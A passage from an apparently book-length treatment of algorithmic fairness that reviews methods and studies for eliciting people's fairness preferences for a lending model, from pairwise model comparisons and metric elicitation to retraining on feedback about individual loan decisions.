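If the lender can identify the 3% beforehand, for example as applicants above a certain age, it can recruit extra members of that group instead. It might survey 100 people from the group and 900 others. To estimate opinion among all applicants, it would then count each answer from the group as 0.3 of a person and each of the others as 1.08, which restores the true proportions. It can still use all 100 answers to estimate the group's own opinion, with a margin of about ten points. This doesn't work for a view scattered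 across the population, because the lender can't tell who holds it before asking. The lender then has to use a larger sample, or put open questions to many kinds of people and follow up on unexpected answers.

All these figures assume random sampling, which a crowdsourcing platform doesn't provide. If the view is half as common on the platform as among applicants, the lender needs to ask 199 people instead of 99 for a 95% chance of finding it once. If the people who hold it don't use the platform at all, perhaps because they can't read its language, no number will be enough. A lender that does find people with the view can still lose it later by averaging their answers with everyone else's.

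## Estimating weights from choices between models

Once the lender has recruited applicants, loan officers and auditors, it needs to estimate each person's preference weights for the measures. Weights are more useful than votes because they work as exchange rates between the measures. A vote for Model 2 shows only that the person preferred Model 2, but if the lender knows that someone would give up one percentage point of accuracy to shrink the EOD by 0.05, it can predict their opinion of models they have never seen, including next year's.

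Researchers either explain the measures and ask people directly for their opinions, or show people pairs of models and infer the weights from their choices. Asking directly is quick, but people may misunderstand the questions. Researchers need many more answers with the indirect method, but it requires no jargon.

### Asking about the measures

In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed eight social-work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, and four parents about software that predicts which reports of child abuse are high-risk. The software was modelled on a tool that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used since 2016. The researchers used diagrams to explain demographic parity, equalised odds and "unawareness", which means leaving an attribute out of the model, and then asked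 directly whether a fair algorithm should satisfy each one. They repeated the questions for five attributes: the child's age, the child's gender, the family's race, its use of public assistance and the perpetrator's gender.

Each measure received 60 answers. Participants said yes to equalised odds in 67% of answers, to demographic parity in 43% and to unawareness in 42%. Some answers depended on the attribute. Seven of the 12 participants wanted parity between boys and girls, but only three wanted it between age groups, because many thought younger children really are at higher risk.

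The lead of equalised odds is less certain than it looks from the percentages. Each person gave the same answer about equalised odds for all five attributes, so the 67% comes from eight people saying yes and four saying no. If all 12 had answered by tossing a coin, eight or more would have said yes about one time in five.

Participants also understood the questions differently. Some thought the researchers were asking whether equal rates would be enough to make an algorithm fair, others whether equal rates were necessary, and others whether somebody should force the algorithm to produce them. A person who likes equal rates but objects to forcing them would say yes to one version and no to another. Even a clear yes doesn't show what the person would give up to get equal rates. Several participants supported equalised odds but didn't want to reduce accuracy for the group that the algorithm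 served better, though this may be the only way to achieve it.

Luo and colleagues came closer to measuring a trade-off in their credit study by asking each participant, before the group negotiation, how much unfairness they would accept. *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of 30 people without AI expertise, also uses a credit-rating model. It examines which features people consider important for fairness and which measure they choose for each. If someone wants demographic parity by gender but equal opportunity by age, the lender needs a separate set of weights for each attribute. Cheng and colleagues' participants rarely made such distinctions, since 88% of each person's answers about a measure were the same across attributes.

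A direct survey can avoid technical terms. *Fairness trade-offs in hiring* (2026) presents a questionnaire of 12 statements, each corresponding to one of six definitions of fairness. The 51 respondents broadly supported equal error rates and leaving sensitive attributes out of the model. They disagreed about demographic parity when the groups have different base rates. The questionnaire is cheap and easy to repeat, but it doesn't make respondents choose between definitions, so someone can endorse both equal error rates and equal acceptance rates without noticing that the lender can't provide both.

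### Asking which model is worse

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) made MTurk workers choose which of two equally accurate algorithms was more discriminatory. The workers saw both algorithms' predictions for ten hypothetical people, along with each person's race, gender and actual outcome. One hundred workers judged predictions of crime and another hundred judged predictions of skin cancer. Each worker compared at most 20 pairs of algorithms.

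The researchers estimated which of four fairness notions best explained each person's answers: demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false-negative rates (equivalent to equal opportunity) and equal false-discovery rates, meaning that the same share of positive predictions is wrong in each group. Each notion started with a probability of 25%, and every answer changed the probabilities.

Suppose someone who follows demographic parity would call Algorithm 1 more discriminatory 70% of the time, while followers of the other three notions would do so 50% of the time. Starting from equal probabilities for the four notions, if a participant picks Algorithm 1, the probability that they follow demographic parity rises to 0.7 × 0.25 / (0.7 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75), or 32%. After eight such answers in a row, it is 83%. Srivastava and colleagues counted a person as matched to a notion once its probability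 passed 80%.

Followers of different notions would answer most pairs the same way, so most answers do little to identify a person's notion. Srivastava and colleagues therefore had a program choose each pair, out of 9,262, by how well the answer was likely to distinguish between the remaining notions. In simulations, identifying a person's notion took about 20 pairs with this method and at least 600 with random pairs.

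Demographic parity matched 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario, while no other fairness notion matched more than 4%. The remaining participants matched none of the notions. These results are hard to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues' interviews, in which equalised odds did best. The settings and questions differed, but the effort needed to judge each notion may also matter. Anyone can easily see that an algorithm has flagged only Black women, whereas comparing error rates requires checking every prediction against the outcome and then counting by group.

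Srivastava and colleagues tested this explanation by calculating the measures for another 20 people per scenario. Demographic parity still matched 17 of the 20 in the crime scenario, but nine of the 20 in the cancer scenario. Nine is less than half, and well below the original 73%, though the researchers treat both results as confirmation. Some of the original support for demographic parity in the cancer scenario may therefore have arisen because the arithmetic was difficult.

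The experiment assigns each person one notion, not a set of weights. It also can't show how much accuracy people would give up, because the two algorithms were always equally accurate. A separate survey by the same researchers tested this by offering three algorithms, one correct for 99% of men and 89% of women, one for 92% and 90%, and one for 86% of each. The third is less accurate for both sexes than either alternative, so the only reason to choose it is equality. Participants put more weight on accuracy, and less on equality, for skin cancer than for flu and for jail time than for bail, so a lender shouldn't use weights from a medical study.

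### The discrete choice model

To turn choices into weights, researchers commonly use the discrete choice model, which economists apply to decisions such as what to buy. It assumes that a person gets some utility from each option and picks the option with more. The utility of model j is

U_j = V_j + ε_j, where V_j = β₁x₁ⱼ + β₂x₂ⱼ + … + βₙxₙⱼ.

The x terms are the model's scores on the measures, and the β terms are the person's weights. The noise term, ε, covers everything else that affects the person's choice, including inattention and considerations the measures leave out.

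The person chooses Model 1 over Model 2 if V₁ + ε₁ > V₂ + ε₂, or equivalently if ε₂ − ε₁ < V₁ − V₂. The probability of this depends on how the noise is distributed. Researchers usually assume that each ε is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two such draws follows the logistic distribution, which gives a simple formula:

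P(Model 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V₁ − V₂)).

If the two models have equal V, the probability is 50%. The probability is 73% if Model 1's V is higher by 1 and 95% if it is higher by 3.

Suppose a loan officer's weights are 0.3 per percentage point of accuracy, 2 for the DPR and −6 for the EOD. The EOD weight is negative because a larger gap is worse.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Difference | Weight | Difference × weight |
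|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 85 | 82 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| DPR | 0.45 | 0.67 | −0.22 | 2 | −0.44 |
| EOD | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | −6 | −1.20 |
| V₁ − V₂ | | | | | −0.74 |

Model 1's extra accuracy doesn't make up for its unfairness, so the officer chooses it with probability 1 / (1 + e^0.74), or 32%, and Model 2 with probability 68%. Dividing one weight by another shows how much of one metric the officer would trade for the other. The officer values one point of accuracy as much as a 0.05 reduction in the EOD, since each is worth 0.3.

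If all three weights were twice as large, the exchange rates would be the same, but the officer would choose Model 2 in 81% of cases. The ratios between the weights therefore reflect a person's priorities, and the overall size of the weights reflects how consistently the person follows them. Someone whose weights are all small may have no strong views or may be clicking at random.

In practice, the lender knows the choices and has to find the weights. Maximum-likelihood fitting finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose the officer prefers Model 2 to Model 1, Model 1 to Model 3, and Model 2 to Model 3. With the weights above, these choices have probabilities of 0.68, 0.67 and 0.81, and their product is 0.37. If the officer cared only about the DPR, with a weight of 2, the product would be 0.05. The first set of weights therefore makes the observed choices about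 seven times as probable.

Three answers are far too few to estimate the weights, though. Doubling all the weights raises the product to 0.62, and tripling them raises it further. Since the officer's choices are perfectly consistent, the fit keeps improving as the weights grow, so no set of weights fits best. Very different weights can also explain the same answers. If the lender only asked about Models 1 and 2, it couldn't tell whether the officer preferred Model 2 for its DPR or for its EOD. The lender needs to ask about many pairs in which the measures vary separately, including some in which they conflict.

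### Two crowdsourced surveys

The discrete choice model can also use rankings, because ranking five models amounts to choosing the best of five, then the best of the remaining four, and so on. Yokota and Nakao (2022), in *A Crowdsourcing Approach to Integrate the Preferences for AI Metrics*, collected rankings of five models from 739 crowd workers, each randomly assigned one of four stakeholder roles. Each group's preferences fitted its role. Random assignment makes it likely that the roles caused the differences, but participants who know their role can work out which preferences are expected of them. Telling participants about the other stakeholders did not change their preferences, so reading a paragraph about other people's interests probably cannot replace negotiating with them.

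In their next survey, reported in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2023), Yokota and Nakao assigned participants no roles and looked for groups in their answers. They recruited US workers on MTurk in December 2022, paid them $2.42 each, and kept 837 of 1,100 responses. Most of the discarded responses came from people who had failed an attention check. Participants read about a hypothetical system that predicts which job applicants an employer will hire. They then saw a table of ten applicants that listed each one's race (Black or White), expertise (high or low), actual result (hired or not) and two models' predictions. They chose the model they thought was better, and repeated this for 20 sets of predictions in total.

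Yokota and Nakao used each person's 20 choices to estimate that person's weights for seven measures. Four concern performance: accuracy, sensitivity (the TPR), precision (the PPV) and specificity (the share of unsuccessful applicants whom the model correctly rejects). The other three concern fairness: disparate impact (the Black acceptance rate divided by the White one), equal opportunity (the same ratio for TPRs) and a measure they call counterfactual fairness. They rescaled each person's weights so that the largest was 1 or −1, then used k-means clustering to group people with similar weights into five clusters.

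| Cluster | People | Favoured | Gave low or negative weight to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 377 | Specificity, accuracy | Precision |
| B | 368 | Precision | Specificity, accuracy |
| C | 41 | Equal opportunity, "counterfactual fairness", sensitivity | Disparate impact |
| D | 29 | Nothing clearly | "Counterfactual fairness", equal opportunity, accuracy, specificity, sensitivity |
| E | 22 | Disparate impact, specificity | Equal opportunity, sensitivity |

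Clusters A and B contain 89% of the participants, and neither showed a clear preference for or against any fairness measure. Yokota and Nakao conclude that most people care more about performance and that averaging everyone's weights could obscure the preferences of the minority who care about fairness. They suggest explaining the importance of fairness to the majority. If they are right, a lender that adopts its respondents' average weights will probably end up with a model like Model 1.

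### Problems with the job-matching weights

Twenty yes-or-no answers provide little information for estimating seven weights. Even if a participant clicks at random, there is about an 8% chance that some set of seven weights explains all 20 answers perfectly, assuming the pairs are varied. The chance is higher for people with real preferences. When a set of weights does explain every answer, the best-fitting weights are infinite, as with the loan officer. Rescaling the largest weight to 1 makes these results look normal, and it also makes a random clicker's weights look as strong as anyone else's.

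A more serious problem is how Yokota and Nakao built the questions. By their description, the two models disagreed about two randomly chosen applicants and were both right about the other eight. On each disagreement, one model had to be right and the other wrong. So in about half of the questions each model made one mistake, and in the rest one model made none and the other made two. Choosing a model with no mistakes reveals little about how someone would trade one kind of mistake against another.

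With so few mistakes, precision and specificity are almost the same measure. Both equal 1 if a model accepts nobody it should reject, and both fall otherwise. If five of the ten applicants were hired, one wrongful acceptance lowers specificity to 0.80 and precision to 0.83. None of these questions can pair a model that is better on precision with one that is better on specificity. The answers can therefore show how much a person dislikes wrongful acceptances, but they give little information about how to divide that dislike between the two measures. A large positive weight on one and a large negative weight on the other may fit about as well as two moderate weights, and a single careless answer could reverse their signs.

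Clusters A and B are nearly equal in size, and their preferences for precision and specificity are reversed, as one would expect if the fitting procedure had split one population more or less arbitrarily. Yokota and Nakao themselves remark that both clusters aim to reduce false positives. They also mix the two up, saying in the results and early in the discussion that cluster A favours specificity and cluster B precision, then later in the discussion saying the opposite. A further problem is that accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the numbers of applicants hired and not hired. If those numbers don't change between questions, no amount of data can separate the weights on these three metrics.

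The lack of interest in fairness may also be an artefact. Yokota and Nakao's ratio for disparate impact can exceed 1, and they multiply it by a single weight. A positive weight therefore means higher is always better. Someone who wants parity would prefer a ratio of 1 to both 0.5 and 1.5, which no single weight can express. If ratios above and below 1 were about equally common, this person would get a weight near zero and look indifferent to fairness. The ratio for equal opportunity has the same flaw, but the lender's DPR doesn't, because it never exceeds 1. The survey is therefore weak evidence that 89% of people don't care about fairness between groups.

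Yokota and Nakao measure "counterfactual fairness" as the share of all applicants who have high expertise and are accepted by the model. This has little to do with the standard definition, which compares the decision about a person with the decision the model would make if that person were in a different group. The measure does not use race, and a model that accepts everybody gets the highest possible score. Cluster C's preference for "counterfactual fairness" is better described as a wish to see qualified people hired.

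The participants were also unusual. All had jobs, 89% were White, and 94.8% said they had developed at least one machine-learning model. Yokota and Nakao accept the last figure and warn that less experienced people may find the task harder. But it seems at least as likely that many participants gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Either way, the sample is a poor guide to what job applicants think.

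The links between clusters and demographics are weaker still. Non-White participants were 1.9 times as common in cluster D as in the whole sample, but this ratio is based on only six people. If race were unrelated to the clusters, a group of 29 would still include six or more non-White people about 9% of the time. With eight characteristics compared across five clusters, a few ratios of this size are likely to occur by chance.

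Much of this is fixable. The survey's 16,740 choices are plenty for estimating average weights, and a statistical model that estimates everybody's weights together would use other people's choices to improve each person's estimate. The lender could also drop measures that nearly duplicate each other and show pairs in which one model is fairer and the other more accurate. Asking the same question twice would show how consistent people are.

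### Choosing the next comparison

A lender can also learn more from each answer by choosing questions based on earlier answers, much as Srivastava and colleagues did with a short list of fairness notions. Metric elicitation uses this approach to estimate weights. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for a simple case without fairness, in which a person cares only about the two kinds of correct decision. For the lender, these are accepting repayers and refusing defaulters. If w is the weight on refusing defaulters and 1 − w is the weight on accepting repayers, the best model accepts everyone whose probability of repaying is at least w. A lender that breaks even when 82% of its borrowers repay therefore has w = 0.82.

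This means the weights can be estimated by searching for the person's favourite cut-off. The algorithm starts with cut-offs of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the person compares the results of each neighbouring pair, making four comparisons. A person's satisfaction rises as the cut-off approaches their favourite and falls beyond it, so the answers show which half of the range to keep. If someone likes 0.75 better than both 0.5 and 1, the algorithm keeps the range from 0.5 to 1, divides it into four and repeats the process. Five rounds, or 20 comparisons, narrow the range to about 0.03.

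Each further halving requires four more comparisons, so the number of comparisons grows only logarithmically with the required precision. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better, and that the error in the estimated weights has a bound that depends on the width of the final range and the noise in the answers.

The proof assumes that a person can answer wrongly only when they find the two models almost equally good. The discrete choice model allows for a mistake on any question, which is more realistic for someone filling in a survey at home. A person with a 5% chance of making a mistake on each question, however easy, has only a 36% chance of answering 20 questions without one. An early mistake can make the algorithm discard the half of the range that contains the right answer, and it never searches that half again.

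Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extended the method to fairness. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, they assume that a person wants to minimise

(1 − λ)(a₁·FPR + a₂·FNR) + λ(b₁·FPR gap + b₂·FNR gap).

The FNR, or false-negative rate, is the share of repayers whom the model refuses. The a terms weight each kind of mistake, the b terms weight each kind of gap between groups, and λ is the importance of fairness relative to performance. The fairness part is proportional to the AOD when b₁ and b₂ are equal, and setting b₁ to zero leaves only the EOD in it.

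The algorithm finds these numbers in three stages. It first searches for a₁ and a₂ using pairs of models whose error rates are the same in both groups. Since there are no gaps, the choices depend only on a₁ and a₂. It then compares models that give group B a trivial rule, such as accepting everyone, while the error rates in group A vary. This fixes which group has the higher rate, so the absolute values in the gaps can be replaced with ordinary differences and the same kind of search can find b₁ and b₂. Once it has the a and b terms, it searches for λ.

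Hiranandani and colleagues give an exact formula for the number of questions, which comes to about 256 for two groups and a tolerance of 0.05. That count includes repeating each search four times, which is unnecessary with so few weights. A single pass takes about 80 questions. With five groups, there are ten pairs to compare, and a single pass takes about 440. Yokota and Nakao's participants took 18 minutes on average to complete a survey with 20 choices. At that pace, even 80 comparisons would take more than an hour.

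The 2020 study used simulated people with randomly generated weights, whose answers always followed those weights. The algorithm recovered the weights closely and then ranked 100 real models on each of four datasets almost exactly as the simulated people would have. This shows that the mathematics works, but real people may not behave like the formula. They may refuse to take seriously a model that lends to everyone in group B. The formula also cannot include demographic parity, because it compares error rates and not acceptance rates. Demographic parity is the notion that matched most of Srivastava and colleagues' participants. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) allows a more flexible, quadratic formula, in which a large gap can count for more than twice as much as one half its size.

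A Bayesian method handles mistaken answers better. In *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning*, Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues never rule out any set of weights completely. They keep a probability for every possible set, as Srivastava and colleagues did for their four notions, and each answer makes some sets more likely and others less. They then choose the question whose answer should reduce the uncertainty most. This tends to be about a pair of models for which plausible sets of weights strongly predict different choices.

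Ozaki and colleagues also ask what they call an improvement request, in which the person looks at one model instead of comparing two and names the measure that most needs to improve. A regulator who looks at Model 1 and picks the DPR has indicated that it matters more at this point than accuracy, the EOD or the AOD. One answer therefore gives three comparisons, but the regulator needs to understand what the measures mean, which is also the main difficulty with direct questions.

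### Trials with real people

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, were the first to try metric elicitation on people. They asked ten participants, aged 25 to 28 and with at least a college degree, to compare models for diagnosing breast cancer. Flow charts and bar charts showed what would happen to 100 patients under each model. The algorithm estimated a weight for finding cancers and another for clearing healthy patients, but the study did not consider fairness between groups.

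The weights ranged from one participant who treated a missed cancer as 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm to two who treated it as 31 times as bad. To check the estimates, Ali and colleagues asked each person to compare 15 more randomly chosen pairs. The estimated weights predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's choices, and more than 85% for nine of the ten people.

That is encouraging, but many random pairs are probably easy. Anyone who thinks missed cancers are much worse than false alarms will answer most of them the same way, so a standard weight of, say, seven to one might have predicted the choices nearly as well. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such baseline. Their interviews provide better evidence for asking indirect questions. Every participant knew that missing a cancer was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse, and they found comparing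 two models easier than naming a number. They also asked for rates as well as counts, and for a description of how each mistake would harm the patient. A lender could easily supply the equivalent information.

The more recent *Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a project at the Wharton School, lets people set the risk thresholds themselves and watch how the fairness measures change. People make a single adjustment instead of a series of comparisons and can see the trade-offs, but they might stop at the first setting that looks acceptable. The researchers are using the tool to study which Pareto-optimal settings people consider fair and what effect the elicitation process itself has.

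*Exploring “Just Noticeable” Group Fairness in Rankings* (2025) tests whether people perceive the differences that fairness measures record. In the experiment, 224 crowd workers made more than 170,000 judgments about ranked lists of 20 or 100 candidates. Their perceptions mostly varied systematically with two common measures of fairness in rankings, but in some cases disagreed with them. If people can't see a difference in the DPR between two models, they will appear not to care about it under any method that infers weights from choices.

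Yokota and Nakao have since moved away from comparisons between whole models. Their 2025 credit-default tool instead infers each group's weights from the marks people put on individual decisions.

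## Using feedback on individual decisions as training examples

Someone who has never heard of the EOD can still judge a refused loan unfair. Such judgments are decision feedback, and a lender can use them in two ways. It can infer people's weights from them, as Yokota and Nakao's credit-default tool does, or it can add the judged decisions to the training data so that the next model imitates the judgments. The second method needs no theory of what people value, but without one it is hard to tell what the model has learned from the feedback.

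### From a mark to a training example

In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) tested the second method in two studies of loan decisions. They trained XGBoost, a popular kind of model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, on records of past customers of the lender Home Credit. Each case's label, "accept" or "refuse", depended on whether the customer had difficulty repaying. Participants then looked at the model's decisions on other applications.

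If a participant marks the model's refusal of an applicant as unfair, the software changes the label from "refuse" to "accept", adds the application to the training data and retrains the model. If the participant marks the refusal as fair, the software adds the application with the label "refuse". Participants can also move sliders to show how much each attribute, such as income, should count.

The first study compared three variants, one using all the marks, one using only the "unfair" marks, and one using all the marks plus the slider settings. For each variant, the researchers trained a pooled model on everybody's feedback at once. They also trained a personal model for each participant, adding that person's marks one at a time.

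The sliders have less influence than a participant might expect. XGBoost's attribute weights change how often the training procedure considers an attribute when it builds a tree. Moving the income slider up gives the model more chances to use income, but the data still determine how much income counts and whether a high income helps or hurts.

### An earlier study with adjustable weights

Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, gave people more direct control. Their model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds the results, so changing a weight can change a decision without retraining. They trained it on 700 past loan decisions from a financial company. The model accepted foreigners at 0.718 times the rate of citizens, compared with 0.854 times in the original data.

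The study's 388 participants spent 20 minutes examining the model's decisions on 300 other applications. The researchers averaged the weights that people suggested for each application and recalculated the decisions. The ratio rose to 0.814, slightly above the usual pass mark of 0.8.

However, of the 230 people who changed any weights, only half would have raised the ratio on their own, to an average of 0.91. The other half would have lowered it, to an average of 0.63. The two groups did not differ significantly in the weight they gave to nationality, but they did differ on other attributes, such as credit risk and the type of loan, so the improvement may have been a side effect of people's views about credit. The researchers also measured the improvement on the same 300 applications that people had edited, which doesn't show that the new weights would help new applicants.

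Participants could also mark decisions as fair or unfair, and most of the "unfair" marks were on loans the model had granted. Of 2,637 such marks, 58% concerned accepted citizens and only 14% concerned rejected foreigners. A lender that flipped the labels on these cases would narrow the gap mainly by refusing more citizens. Nakao and colleagues didn't retrain their model on the marks, and they warned that a few relabelled examples might not be enough to make a model fairer.

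### Study 1: marking without seeing the effects

In Taka and colleagues' first study, 58 people without a background in AI had 20 minutes to mark as many of 1,000 applications as they liked. They didn't see how their marks affected the model. The researchers tested the retrained models on 30,000 cases not used in training. The original model was 66.59% accurate, with a DPR of 0.76 for gender, 0.65 for marital status and 0.46 for age.

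In the pooled models, DPR improved by 2.02% and EOD by 7.01%, averaged over the three variants and three attributes. These percentages are relative to the starting values, and the absolute changes are small. For example, DPR for age rose from 0.46 to 0.47. EOD improved most for marital status, from 0.23 to 0.19, in the variant that used only "unfair" marks. This variant also lost the most accuracy, dropping from 66.59% to 64.95%, a relative loss of 2.47%, or about 490 more wrong decisions in the 30,000 test cases.

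The paper also reports an average improvement of 10.67% in AOD, which doesn't match its own table. The nine changes in the table average 4.4%, and only one exceeds 10%.

The personal models mostly changed less. About a quarter of participants made the DPR for gender worse. Almost everyone improved the AOD for gender, but most people worsened it for marital status and age. The scores varied so much after each new mark that the researchers reported a running average over all of a person's retrained models instead of the final model's score.

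The results also depend heavily on details of the analysis. An earlier paper on the same 58 people, *Exploring the Impact of Lay User Feedback for Improving AI Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023), found that using all the marks worsened the DPR for marital status by 3.57%, while the later paper reports a 1.77% improvement. With the slider settings included, the DPR for age worsened by 5.77% in the earlier paper and improved by 1.03% in the later one. These differences are larger than an average improvement of 2%, and they must come from how the researchers processed the feedback or trained the models, because the feedback itself was the same.

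### Could random marks have done as well?

Neither of Taka and colleagues' studies compares people's marks with random label flips or with a standard mitigation method. This matters because random changes can make a model look fairer. If a lender reverses a randomly chosen share f of its decisions, a group's true-positive rate r becomes r(1 − 2f) + f. The gap between two groups' true-positive rates therefore shrinks by a proportion of 2f, as does the gap between their false-positive rates. Accuracy a falls by f(2a − 1).

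For the model in study 1, reversing 4.9% of decisions at random would lower accuracy by 1.64 percentage points, as much as the "unfair"-only variant did. It would also shrink every EOD and AOD by 9.9%. The table compares the pooled results, averaged over gender, marital status and age, with random reversals that reduce accuracy by the same amount.

| Variant | Accuracy after retraining | Reduction in EOD | Reduction in AOD | Reduction in both from random reversals |
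|---|---|---|---|---|
| All marks | 66.11% | 5.7% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| "Unfair" marks only | 64.95% | 7.6% | 7.0% | 9.9% |
| All marks and weights | 65.53% | 7.8% | 4.8% | 6.4% |

Participants' feedback did better than random reversals on EOD in two of the three variants and worse on AOD in all three. The comparison is approximate, because retraining a model on random marks wouldn't have exactly the same effect as reversing its decisions at random. A proper control would retrain the model on random marks. Without one, study 1 is weak evidence that the participants' judgments made the model fairer, since arbitrary changes might have done about as well.

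### Study 2: marking with the effects on screen

In the second study, 66 people each looked at up to 100 applications. After every piece of feedback, the software retrained that person's own model and displayed its new accuracy, DPR and AOD. The only label participants could give a decision was "unfair", but they could also adjust the weights or undo their last change if they disliked the result. Afterwards, the researchers combined everyone's feedback into pooled models.

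| | Original model | Pooled, "unfair" marks | Pooled, "unfair" marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| DPR, gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| DPR, marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| DPR, age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| AOD, gender | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| AOD, marital status | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| AOD, age | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

Both pooled models were less accurate than the original and less fair by gender and age on these two measures. With the weights included, AOD for gender worsened by 45.91% and DPR for age by 22.92%. Taka and colleagues say the gender results can still count as fair, for example because DPR stays above 0.8, but DPR falls to 0.78 in the model with weights.

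On one measure, AOD for age, the personal models improved by 5% to 7% on average, while the pooled models worsened by 13% to 24%. One possible reason is that participants could see and undo the effects of their feedback on their own model but not on the pooled one. Another is that everyone saw the applications in the same order, so many people marked the same few cases and the pooled data contained many copies of them.

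These measures may also not have captured what participants wanted. Before the task, 31 of the 66 chose the statement that people should be treated the same whether or not the law protects them, which the researchers link to counterfactual fairness. Another 25 preferred a statement about groups, and nine preferred similar treatment for similar people. Someone who wants the model to ignore age might accept a worse DPR for age if that is the result.

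The attributes people adjusted suggest a similar mismatch. In study 1, people most often changed the weight of car ownership (39 people, by an average of −63%), followed by gender (28 people, by an average of −73%). Those who changed the weights of income and property ownership increased them by an average of 313% and 283%, respectively. In study 2, 44 people adjusted age, 39 income, 33 years in the current job and 28 car ownership. Taka and colleagues suggest that people may have been judging whether applicants could afford the loan, and the gap between men and women doesn't measure whether feedback about affordability worked.

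Participants also found the task hard. On a standard workload questionnaire with a scale of about 20 points, they rated mental demand at 17.2, effort at 17.0 and time pressure at 14.3. Thirty-five people said they judged fairness by looking through applications and following their intuition. Seventeen complained of too much information or too little time. Taka and colleagues recommend giving participants at least an hour instead of 20 minutes.

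### When people disagree about a case

Suppose the model refuses an applicant, and 30 of 58 people mark the refusal as unfair while 28 mark it as fair. The training data then contain 58 copies of the same application, 30 with the label "accept" and 28 with the label "refuse". A model like this usually learns by minimising log loss, which for these copies is

−30 ln p − 28 ln(1 − p),

where p is the predicted probability that "accept" is correct. The loss is lowest when 30/p = 28/(1 − p), which gives p = 30/58, or 0.52. The copies therefore pull the prediction towards 0.52, and the other training data determine how close it gets. If it gets there and the cut-off is 0.5, the applicant receives the loan on a margin of two people.

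The model also can't learn why people disagreed, because the training data describe the applicant but not the person who marked the decision. If all the loan officers thought the refusal was fair and all the borrowers thought it was unfair, a prediction of 0.52 would match neither group's view.

Using only the "unfair" marks removes the 28 dissenters. All 30 remaining copies have the label "accept", so they pull the prediction towards 1. If one person had objected and 57 had approved, the single remaining copy would also pull the prediction towards 1, though less strongly. Taka and colleagues include this variant because people may find it easier to recognise unfair decisions than fair ones. That may be true, but the variant treats every mark as a successful complaint, whereas a lender would normally investigate a complaint before reversing the decision.

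*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on how people label data for machine learning, and criticises the common practice of treating disagreement as noise and removing it by majority vote. This criticism is especially relevant to fairness, because disagreement about fairness is the reason for consulting several people. Personal models preserve the disagreement, but a lender can't give each applicant 58 different answers, so it still needs a voting rule or some other way to combine them.

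### What a "fair" mark teaches the model

The applications in study 1 had no recorded outcomes, so a "fair" mark just turned the model's own prediction into a label. If the model accepted someone with a predicted probability of 0.7, a "fair" mark would add the label "accept" and push the prediction towards 1. The decision would stay the same, but the model would become more confident about this applicant and others like them without any new information about who repays.

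Training on this feedback might also reinforce the model's mistakes. The model was wrong in about a third of cases with known outcomes. If people spread 300 "fair" marks evenly over its decisions, about 100 of the new labels would also be wrong. Participants could avoid this only if they predicted repayment better than the model did or had some other reason to reject its mistakes.

"Fair" marks are also likely to outnumber "unfair" ones. Participants in Nakao and colleagues' study marked an average of 27.8 decisions as fair and 6.8 as unfair, so about 80% of the training labels from these marks would have repeated the model's own predictions. Munir and colleagues cite evidence that people who check a model's output are more likely to confirm a plausible answer than to do the work needed to disagree. A "fair" mark may therefore mean that someone thought carefully and agreed, or that they noticed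 no problem.

Study 2 avoided this problem by dropping "fair" marks, but it may have had another problem. Its applications did have recorded outcomes, and Taka and colleagues write that they flipped the "target value" of each case marked unfair. If this means the recorded outcome instead of the model's prediction, some marks would have had the opposite of the intended effect. Suppose the model refuses someone whose recorded label is "accept", and a participant objects. Flipping the recorded label would add the case as "refuse", the decision the participant objected to. The model was wrong in about 30% of cases, so this could matter a great deal. Developers who use the method should flip the model's prediction.

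### Careless and malicious marks

Some participants will click through without paying attention. Nakao and colleagues removed 155 people, 29% of those who took part, because they had finished implausibly fast, hadn't used the interface or hadn't completed the questionnaires. A lender can find such participants in its activity logs, but someone who spends 20 minutes carefully making malicious marks will look conscientious there.

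Malicious marks can do a lot of damage because of how Taka and colleagues weighted the feedback. A few hundred marks would have almost no effect among the 70,000 past customers in the original data, so the researchers adjusted the weights to make the two sources contribute equally. They don't give the total number of marks, but if there were 500 and the two sources had equal total weight, each mark would count as much as 140 past customers, and the average participant would count as much as 1,200.

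Now suppose that one participant wants fewer loans for group B and spends 20 minutes marking 50 of its acceptances as unfair. With the same weighting, these marks count as 7,000 refusals. If group B makes up half of the original data and 30% of its cases have the label "accept", the new refusals alone would reduce that share to 25%, making group B look less creditworthy.

The weighting would have an even stronger effect in the personal models if the researchers applied it at every step. The first application a participant marked would count as much as all 70,000 original cases together, which might explain why the scores jumped around so much.

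Taka and colleagues discuss ignoring "bad actors" or leaving out some of their feedback, but point out that what counts as bad depends on the fairness measure. If a lender discards everyone whose marks worsen the DPR, the remaining marks will almost certainly improve it. The lender might as well have optimised the DPR directly, without asking for feedback. Such a filter would also remove honest participants who care about something other than the DPR.

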